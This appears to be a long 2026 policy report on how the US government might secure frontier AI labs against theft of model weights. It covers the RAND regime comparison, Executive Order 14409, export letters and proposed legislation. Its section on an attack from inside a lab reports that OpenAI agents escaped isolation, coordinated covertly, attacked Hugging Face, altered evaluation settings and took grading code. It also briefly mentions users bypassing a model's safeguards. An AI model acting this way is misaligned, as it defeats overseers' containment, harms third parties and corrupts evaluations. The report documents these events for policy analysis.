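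IAPS's researchers worried most about whether anyone would carry out the security measures. The president had issued three executive orders alongside the plan, all meant to promote or speed up American AI, and none dealt with the plan's security recommendations. Agencies were also losing staff and money, so they would have to choose which recommendations to pursue. The plan mentions CAISI 17 times, yet no statute guaranteed that CAISI would continue to exist.

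Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS argued that even the secure data centres might protect little unless the government required its contractors to use them. He wanted the requirement to cover training and fine-tuning as well as running the finished model, because a foreign state could attack at any of those stages.

Janet Egan, who co-wrote CNAS's submission, saw the plan as a first step. She thought companies lacked the threat intelligence they needed to mount a proportionate defence, and that the promised collaboration would help supply it. In the longer term, she added, "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed". She also wanted the help to reach data centre operators, since many labs depend on facilities run by other companies.

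### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

A match in the table between a recommendation and the plan does not show that the organisation influenced the plan. IST said it was "heartened" to find its concerns there, but the House Science Committee (2026) counts more than 10,000 public comments behind the document, and with so many, almost any sensible recommendation will match something. Anthropic, Google and IAPS all asked for more threat information, for example, and nobody outside the White House can tell which of them persuaded it, if any did.

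Some of the ideas also predated the comments. President Biden's 2024 memorandum had already made it government policy to protect AI from foreign spies. The commenters may also have been influenced by the administration, which had made its dislike of burdensome rules clear in its request for comments in the Federal Register (2025).

A distinctive request that reappears in the plan is better evidence of influence than a common one. In 2024, IAPS researchers published what they call the first full report on verifying the location of AI chips, which could help enforce export controls. IAPS's March 2025 submission asked for a feasibility study, and the plan then recommended exploring the idea. But members of both parties in Congress had also proposed a chip security bill, so officials could have encountered the idea without reading the submission.

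## RAND's 2025 comparison of four ways to govern lab security

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to help labs protect their models but set no consequences for labs that declined. On 7 October, Mitch and colleagues published a RAND study of what might make labs protect their models. They compared four options, from a new law backed by fines to voluntary cooperation, and did not recommend any one of them over the others.

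### Lessons from other industries

Three of the four options are compliance regimes, which are systems of security requirements, checks and penalties that cover a class of firms. To design them, Mitch and colleagues studied American regimes that protect nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, classified information held by contractors, other sensitive defence information, and the cloud services that federal agencies use. They count seven regimes, although their overview lists these eight. They also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

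The interviews dealt mainly with which security measures labs found hardest and what help government could offer, so they bear more on voluntary cooperation than on the three regimes. Some officials were reluctant to take part while a new administration was settling in, and few interviewees worked at a lab at the time. The industry cases have a more serious limit, because little public data exists on how well the regulated firms withstood attacks. The study could examine whether firms followed the rules but seldom whether the rules kept attackers out, so it could not establish which approach produces the best security.

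Mitch and colleagues concluded from these cases that a regime needs four things: a leader with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that firms meet them; and enforcement. Firms complied less where any of the four was weak. For example, the federal rules on health records cover more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations, but the office that enforces them lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60. Breaches rose sharply over the same period. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check merchants missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates.

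Requirements can specify a method or a result. A rule that every chemical site must have a fence makes little sense for a laboratory in one building on an open university campus. If the rule instead requires keeping outsiders away from the chemicals, the university can lock the building. This flexibility requires each firm to have staff who can write a sound security plan, and the regulator to have staff who can judge it. Small clinics have struggled to meet this requirement. Frontier labs are few and employ their own security engineers, so rules about results should suit them better.

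### The electric grid and the defence contractors

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry then set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards. Utilities share electricity, so one careless company can black out its neighbours, and all of them had reason to want common rules. But some did not follow the standards, and NERC had no power to enforce them. It asked Congress for that power and got it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry still drafts the standards, but the federal government approves them and makes them mandatory.

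The grid's regime turned advice into binding rules, but this does not prove that the rules work. Federal auditors found in 2019 that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised best practice. The case is a good argument for letting government enforce rules that industry helps to write, as Google proposed for frontier labs in June 2026. It gives less support to voluntary rules for labs, because some utilities did not comply even though they could black out one another, and a lab suffers less directly when a rival has its weights stolen.

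The defence case shows how a regime can fail when compliance isn't checked. The Defense Department required contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information but let them vouch for their own compliance. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from a defence trade association, traces the resulting audit to 248 cyber incidents that contractors had reported in just over three years. The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate contracts at only nine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) records deficiencies at the nine in basics such as multifactor logins, strong passwords and fixing known weaknesses. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process for verifying contractors' security.

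Mitch and colleagues present the department's response, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), as the lesson learned. CMMC would require many contractors to get an independent assessment to remain eligible for contracts. SecurityWeek reported that new contracts would start to require one on 10 November 2026.

That remedy has since stalled. In July 2026, the department suspended the independent assessments but kept self-assessment, according to *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026). *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the suspension to prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. By September, the department had received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's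 *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department planned to rely on self-assessments and government-led checks in the meantime. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to repair the programme.

Contractors broke the rules when nobody checked, and the government then found that checks cost the firms too much and that there were too few assessors to do them. Frontier labs could bear the cost much more easily, but the shortage of assessors might be worse. There are only a few labs to inspect, but an inspector would have to understand both AI systems and the methods of foreign intelligence services.

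### The four options

Mitch and colleagues worked out the three regimes in detail as illustrations and described voluntary cooperation as a list of services government could offer.

| Option | Leader | Firms covered | Checks | Consequences of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | Developers of general-purpose models, with duties that rise with training computation | Registration, audits, inspections, attack tests by government, whistleblower reports | A deadline for repairs, then fines, suspension of work or public naming |
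| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office sets policy; the General Services Administration runs the scheme | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Audit by an accredited outside assessor, regular scans, periodic renewal | Suspension or loss of permission to serve agencies |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium of labs and security experts | Labs that choose to join | Self-assessment, outside audit, continued monitoring | Suspension or loss of the certificate, public disclosure |
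| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Each lab, with help from agencies | None, except by choice | None required | None |

Government-enforced standards would need an act of Congress. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would set the thresholds. In the study's example, a developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would face the strictest duties. It would have to adopt a fixed set of controls and achieve results such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from copying or altering its weights. NSA or CISA teams could test whether it had. A developer that used between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations would have an audit every year. Below 10²³, a developer would only register its models, adopt the basic controls and certify its own compliance. The example has no lower limit, so it could cover small general-purpose models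 that nobody would consider a target for spies, which is the kind of overreach that opponents of mandates expect.

Authorisation for federal use could begin sooner because it needs only a White House memorandum and a new clause in procurement rules. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Agencies already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved clouds, but the labs don't have to apply the same full controls where they develop the models. The new scheme would close that gap. It would require up to SL3 on RAND's scale for models that handle personal or financial data, SL4 for data such as law enforcement records, and SL5 for Secret and Top Secret material. Since RAND had judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, a strict reading could have left intelligence agencies with no model they were allowed to use.

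In the industry-led option, labs would write the standards with outside experts, and government liaisons would attend without a vote. Member labs would be bound by the consortium's decisions, but the harshest penalty would be losing their certificate and having the reasons published. The closest precedent is the payment card rules, which Mitch and colleagues describe inconsistently. They write in one chapter that the card industry enforces its own standards, and in another that enforcement depends on powers granted by government. The difference matters because a consortium of AI labs would have no such powers.

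The collaborative option contains the most practical detail. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of the measures from RAND's 2024 study with existing standards and found that several, including monitoring how staff interact with weights, had no detailed standard. They want NIST to fill these gaps and one agency to act as the labs' main contact. An industry interviewee complained that government shares too much technical data that companies can get themselves and too little of the broader assessment that executives need, such as how heavily a foreign state is targeting their industry.

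Government attack teams could test labs for longer than commercial testers usually do. CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, while the commercial tests the study reviewed typically lasted two or three months. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to imitate foreign spy agencies. But these teams were short of staff and in heavy demand, and CISA had lost some of its testers in early 2025.

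The study suggests screening employees by extending security clearances to researchers who work on no federal contract, though only US citizens could receive one. A narrower background check could include foreign nationals, but the government would need new legal authority to run it. Alternatively, a lab could submit names and receive a pass or fail for each, as chemical plants once did. The chemical plant programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants.

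### A lab with no federal contracts

Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it only to private businesses. The company earns $5 billion a year and protects the model's weights poorly.

Government-enforced standards would be mandatory for this lab because its model is above the top threshold. The lab would have to register the model, submit a security plan, admit inspectors and report any serious breach within 72 hours. If inspectors found critical failures, it might have 30 days to repair them. In the study's example, fines for critical violations start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, possibly capped at 2 per cent of annual revenue. For this lab the cap is $100 million, which it would reach after 18 days. A lab racing to finish a valuable model might pay the fine and carry on. The more serious threat is that the regulator could halt training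 or deployment until the lab fixes the problem.

Authorisation for federal use would not affect the lab, because it has no government business to lose. That would change if a cloud company began offering the lab's model to federal agencies, since the scheme depends on who uses a model as well as who signed the contract.

Industry certification would bind a lab only after it joined the consortium. A lab with weak security has a reason to stay out, since joining would mean an audit. Its business customers could pressure it to join by refusing to buy uncertified models, but the consortium's rules would not require them to do so.

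Under the collaborative option, the lab could invite a government team to attack its systems but would not have to fix the weaknesses the team reported.

Only the law could bind this lab without its consent. But many leading labs sell to the US government, so authorisation for federal use would cover more frontier labs than this example suggests. It would be least effective for a lab's newest model, which agencies may not use yet.

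### The ratings

Mitch and colleagues rated each option on the security it would achieve, the likelihood of compliance and how well it would minimise the burden on industry. The last column below reverses their burden scale, so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
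| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements based on reasoning about incentives: a law reaches more firms than a contract does, and a voluntary body that demands too much will lose members. No frontier lab has operated under any of the three regimes as described, and the study gives no scoring procedure that would let others reproduce the ratings. The reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't show how large the differences are. For instance, the study doesn't establish that going from medium to high security is worth going from medium to high burden.

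The first two columns also overlap. The study marks down authorisation for federal use on both security and compliance because firms can opt out. If the security column measured only how strong the protection had to be, the order at the top might change. The government-enforced option would protect more labs, but its controls correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4. The strictest tier of authorisation for federal use requires SL5, though only from the few labs that handle the most secret data.

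The high rating for compliance depends on the law lasting and on someone enforcing it. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical security programme expire in 2023, and CISA has been unable to enforce the programme's rules since.

The burden on labs depends on what a regime protects as well as who runs it. The study started from RAND's work on model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later found that protecting algorithmic secrets at the upper levels would probably restrict daily work more than protecting weights, so a law that covered both could burden labs considerably more than one that covered only weights.

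### Whether the choice depends on the risk

Mitch and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend mainly on why a regime is needed, how dangerous frontier AI seems, and whether market incentives are enough to address the danger. Decision-makers who expect catastrophic harm may need a government-led regime with strict standards, while those who expect moderate harm may prefer certification or voluntary cooperation.

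The ratings broadly support this. Stronger security mostly comes with a heavier burden, so how much burden is worth accepting depends on how much harm the security would prevent. But the table rates industry certification better than self-regulation on security and compliance and no worse on burden, so by these ratings nobody should choose self-regulation, however small they think the risk. Elsewhere in the study, however, Mitch and colleagues describe the burden of certification as moderate, which would make it heavier than that of self-regulation. In that case, self-regulation could still be the best option for someone who thinks the risk is small.

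The conclusion is also weaker for someone at the other extreme, who shares Aschenbrenner's fear that China will eventually use everything it has to steal a model. That person would want SL5 at every leading lab, which none of the four options requires. The proposed law aims for about SL4, one level lower.

A severe risk also does not make government good at managing it. A person could expect catastrophe and still oppose a federal regulator after seeing the health investigators' workload or the suspended assessments of defence contractors. In a later RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) started from the worst harms and still suggested that decision-makers might do well to concentrate on promising approaches that need no federal involvement. Romanosky had peer-reviewed the 2025 comparison.

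Decision-makers can also combine the options. All three regimes would rely on technical standards that were still incomplete, and writing those standards is the first task listed under the collaborative option. A government could start there, share intelligence and test willing labs while it debated a law. That sequence risks delay, since Congress did not give the electric grid's standards legal force until 40 years after the first great blackout. Someone who thinks a damaging theft is likely soon therefore has reason to start on the legislation at the same time.

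## The June 2026 executive order and the dispute over voluntary review

At the start of 2026, federal policy on lab security still rested on the voluntary help promised in the AI Action Plan. Many people asked for more after a powerful new model in April and a break-in by AI agents in July. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. Its text makes the review voluntary, but commentators disagree over whether it is voluntary in practice.

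### A model worth stealing

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them less clear.

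Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at CSET that studies AI and cybersecurity, explained to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April why such a model attracts spies (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He said China could not try Mythos as a customer, so it would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI companies also held a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which a thief could use without taking any weights. Labs therefore have to guard the backlog as well as the weights.

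Lohn did not think China wanted everything American labs had. He thought Chinese developers were competing to spread cheap, adequate models as widely as possible, and American companies to build the most capable ones. China blocked American AI services and, according to testimony he cited, had bought none of the American chips that the United States had recently allowed it to buy. These points are less reassuring for a model useful for hacking, because a spy agency would want the best tool available, whatever Chinese companies were selling.

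### An attack from inside a lab

In July, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's own models compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved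 private grading code.

Until then, the debate had mostly been about outsiders trying to get in and employees who might help them. The five classes of attacker on RAND's scale are all people. An agent running inside a lab is already on the internal network, which a foreign spy has to work to reach. Some of the defences proposed against spies also work against such an agent, including isolated networks, narrow permissions and close monitoring. Aschenbrenner had already noted that an isolated data centre could contain an escaped model. Other defences, such as background checks and intelligence briefings about Chinese hackers, would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

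In the July break-in, a lab's poor containment harmed another company, whereas a theft harms the lab itself. Harm to others is the usual argument for a legal duty, and it holds even if one trusts companies to protect their own property.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, after the White House had cancelled a signing planned for May. It therefore responds to Mythos and predates the Hugging Face break-in. Its third section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting other agencies, 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

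1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing passes the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
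5. Government and developer together choose the partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage may last. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The section's final clause, mentioned earlier, rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

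In the order's opening policy statement, the White House promises to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section assigns an agency to protect labs. The instructions on cyber defence cover government systems and critical infrastructure. A new clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The attorney general is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, the approach a16z had recommended for AI harms in general.

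The order sets no security standard for labs. Section 3 mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access to a developer's model, so a lab could complete the review with its own weights poorly guarded. Three days later, the president's security memorandum offered help to labs, also on a voluntary basis.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the review could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might not be enough to find the dangers. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. Funding was also uncertain, because the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

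The dispute also covered which agency should do the testing. The order gives the main roles to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and a consultative role to NIST, which houses CAISI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes putting CAISI in charge of evaluation and having Congress define each agency's role by statute. A sensible review would need both CAISI and the NSA, whichever led it, because CAISI has more experience of testing models with their developers and the NSA knows more about how a foreign intelligence service would use one to attack.

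### The Commerce Department's letter

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on 12 June, ten days after the president had disclaimed licensing. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

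David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version of events. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

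The dispute was about misuse by customers, not theft, but using export controls also has consequences for lab security. Rozenshtein considered weights the easiest part of a model to fit under export law. But when users reach a model over the internet, its weights never leave the developer's servers. A control on them would mainly affect lab staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, because the law treats giving a foreign employee controlled technology as an export to that person's country. Export control would then work as crude personnel vetting, excluding people by nationality without examining whether any of them is a spy. Rozenshtein warned that it might also shut out researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

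According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. This would give government a much larger role than the contract terms Anthropic had requested in 2025. The power used in the letter was like the one he described, but there was no published assessment or standard behind it.

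*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the June order and the letter as signs of the securitisation that critics of Aschenbrenner had warned about, in which decisions about access to AI move out of open politics. The secrecy of the benchmark supports that reading. Some secrecy is justified, because a public test of hacking ability could show attackers which skills the government fears most. But that does not justify secrecy about procedure, such as how a company can appeal or how long a decision may take.

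### The unpublished framework

The White House reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished. Open questions included which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

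Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center, that the government now decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. He argued that these powers together amount to licensing, whatever the order calls them.

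Conner's best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it launched the model only to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner thought that what had happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat, so a company in OpenAI's position could hardly refuse.

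Other pressures to take part do not depend on a threat. hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the government helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. However, the same newsletter says that a framework nobody has to join could become irrelevant.

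The order's text supports calling the system voluntary, since it contains no penalty for a developer that skips the review. *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, records that the administration has stressed that the system is voluntary. The letter to Anthropic rested on separate export powers that any administration could have used without the order. Companies also have their own reasons to take part, since government testers may find dangers they missed, and early notice lets hospitals and banks repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

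Conner's two main examples came before the framework was finished, which weakens his argument about it. They show how the administration behaved in June and July, not what the framework requires. They do show that a government request was enough to delay a major launch. In an August paper, ARI (2026) went further, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. Both ARI and Conner wanted Congress to legislate, so describing the existing system as unaccountable helped their case.

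A better test would be a developer that declined the review and released a covered model anyway. The scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper if the government did nothing, but Conner would be right if it sent another export letter. For now, a company considering refusal has to guess how the government would respond, and the Anthropic episode gives it good reason to be cautious.

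The question also matters for preventing theft, because officials who can delay a release can use that power to demand better protection of the model's weights. But the criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials ask about security at all.

### Calls for legal duties after July

The Hugging Face break-in quickly led to bills in Congress. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that a new House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from that week, is closer to a security mandate. According to *Frontier Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), it would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developers were controlling catastrophic risks. Large developers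 would also have to report catastrophic risks from models used only inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The duty to report on internal use covers the gap that the break-in exposed. Executive Order 14409 lets developers involve the government while a model is under development, but its 30-day window is tied to a planned release. OpenAI's agents caused their damage during an internal test, when a company might not yet have told anyone about a model.

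In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a milder idea under discussion in the Senate, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The next day, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups urged Senate leaders to make independent audits compulsory and to let government set binding safety standards. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. ARI's 2025 proposal had let most labs refuse to be tested.

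OpenAI moved further from its voluntary offer of March 2025. After the break-in, it wrote that governments should require developers, companies that host models, and companies that build products on them to secure the systems they control. A duty this broad makes sense for cybersecurity in general, but labs would need a much stricter rule than their customers, because a foreign state looking for unreleased weights will go to the developer.

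On 29 September, Trump announced an accord with technology executives that Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, describes as voluntary. Companies committed to internal controls, outside audits, board supervision and attention to cybersecurity. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Steinbock objected that it had no effective means of enforcement. That objection applied equally to the White House commitments of 2023, though the accord adds external auditing, which those commitments lacked.

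### Proposals for labs and for the review

Lohn had asked for mandatory standards before either the order or the break-in. He told the Commission that state laws made only general demands about cybersecurity, and he wanted a more specific federal rule. The rule could exempt small firms by copying California's thresholds, which use a company's computing budget and revenue of at least $500 million. That would address much of a16z's complaint about compliance costs, except perhaps for its most heavily funded start-ups.

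Lohn suggested that if Congress did not act, CISA might be able to order model developers to adopt security measures or at least report breaches. The Transportation Security Administration had imposed cybersecurity directives on pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump, and CISA has a similar role for information technology. However, CISA had lost staff to layoffs, which would make any directive harder to enforce.

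Finally, Lohn proposed that before Congress gives AI companies energy, financing or relief from regulation, it should demand assurances that they can protect what they build. Otherwise, he argued, taxpayers would pay for technology that China could take. IFP had suggested a similar exchange for new data centres, but his would apply to any developer that wanted government help.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published anonymously in November, contains the most intrusive of these plans. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and security and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels, each with required safeguards, based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks, with full access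 to facilities and models. They would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk and protected the model from theft and misuse.

Resident examiners could catch a weakness while engineers were still building a system, which an annual audit would miss. They could also have watched internal tests like the one OpenAI lost control of. But the shortage of assessors that delayed the Defense Department's checks on contractors could delay this plan too. The plan's section on penalties covers AI for military and intelligence missions, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the harm. It does not explain what an examiner could do about a careless lab with no defence work.

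Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes keeping the voluntary review and making it more credible. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors because they already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, which could usefully include how well a partner protects its access, because each new partner is another place from which a model might leak.

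*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 30 November 2026) starts from the premise that protecting frontier labs is a national security responsibility that government should not leave to companies' business judgement. It addresses its eight steps to the president, which avoids waiting for Congress but limits what the steps can achieve. A president can offer help, set contract terms and use export powers, but needs a statute to create a general security duty with fines.

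| Proposal | What it would change | Mandate or partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn | Federal security standards or CISA directives; assurances before public support; more threat sharing | Mainly mandate |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels with required safeguards; federal examiners inside labs | Mandate |
| Federation of American Scientists | Outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark; public criteria for partners | Partnership |
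| Feldman and colleagues | Presidential action to make lab security a government responsibility | Rejects laissez-faire; compatible with either |

### The dispute over cryptography research

In December, government and the labs had to coordinate over cryptographic discoveries that no statute or order had anticipated. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack that an internal Claude model had found, but cryptographers who reviewed it concluded that it did not break the American standards. The labs had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which they reported to the government but did not publish. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that these discoveries had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods,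 although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

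Partnership achieved a good deal here. The companies disclosed the weaknesses though no law required it, and they limited who could see them, as Aschenbrenner had wanted labs to do with algorithmic secrets. But when the agency reportedly wanted more than the companies would give, there was no agreed way to settle the disagreement. Executive Order 14409 covers the review of models, and its clearinghouse deals with software flaws, but neither provision gives the NSA authority over what a lab may research.

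The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because an unpublished weakness in encryption could help it spy on foreign communications. No public evidence suggests that this was its motive, but a statute could reduce the suspicion by giving another body a say in when to keep a weakness secret and when to tell the people who rely on the encryption.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Lohn had estimated in April that Chinese models were about half a year behind the American leaders. If that gap also holds for cryptography, guarding the findings might give defenders some months to replace vulnerable systems, but pausing research would not by itself replace them.

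## Why the positions differ

Supporters of a mandate, partnership and laissez-faire mostly agree that foreign states want what frontier labs have. They disagree about how much harm a theft would do and how soon, whether companies bear enough of that harm to pay for protection, and how much security slows research. They also disagree about whether SL5 is attainable, whether government is competent and can be trusted with the power, and whether rivals would soon catch up without stealing anything. Changing their mind on any one of these questions could lead someone to support a different position.

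### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A lab can buy better security for $1 billion, which would reduce the chance that a foreign state steals its best model by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the lab $3 billion and society $20 billion, including the lab's loss.

The lab expects the security to save it 20 per cent of $3 billion, or $0.6 billion, which is less than the $1 billion price, so it declines to buy. Society expects to save 20 per cent of $20 billion, or $4 billion, and would be $3 billion better off if the lab bought the security. A subsidy above $0.4 billion would change the lab's choice. A mandate would also make the lab buy the security, but it is worthwhile only if the resulting delay costs less than $3 billion.

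Some of that delay might come from the security measures themselves rather than from inspections or paperwork. A subsidized lab would then lose that time too, and it would want more than $0.4 billion to make up for it.

| Question | Number in dispute | Who disputes it | Where the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm would a theft do? | Society's loss, $20 billion | Sceptics of catastrophe say less; Aschenbrenner would say far more | Below $5 billion, the security is not worth its price even without delay |
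| Do companies bear enough of the harm? | The lab's loss, $3 billion | Supporters of laissez-faire say more | Above $5 billion, the lab buys the security unprompted |
| How far does security slow research? | The cost of delay | Investors say it is high | Above $3 billion, a mandate does more harm than good |
| Is strong security attainable? | The 20-point cut in risk | Those who think states will get in anyway say less | Below 5 points, the security is not worth its price |
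| Can government help? | The lab's cost, $1 billion | Supporters of partnership say help would lower it | Below $0.6 billion, the lab buys the security unprompted |
| Would rivals catch up anyway? | Society's loss again | Some supporters of open weights say less | Below $5 billion, as above |

A supporter of laissez-faire might put the lab's own loss at $6 billion, in which case the lab would expect to save $1.2 billion and would need no encouragement. A supporter of partnership might reply that free government intelligence and testing would halve the lab's cost to $0.5 billion, below the $0.6 billion it expects to save. Someone who wants a mandate and shares Aschenbrenner's fears might put society's loss at $1 trillion, which makes the expected saving $200 billion. However, a person who believes in a race to superintelligence should also assign a much higher cost to delay.

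### How much harm, and how soon

Supporters of a mandate tend to expect a theft to harm the whole country, through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a lost military advantage. Supporters of partnership more often worry about a shrinking lead over China, which is serious but easier to recover from. Many supporters of laissez-faire doubt that catastrophe is likely. Meta's chief AI scientist, quoted by Mitch and colleagues, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023.

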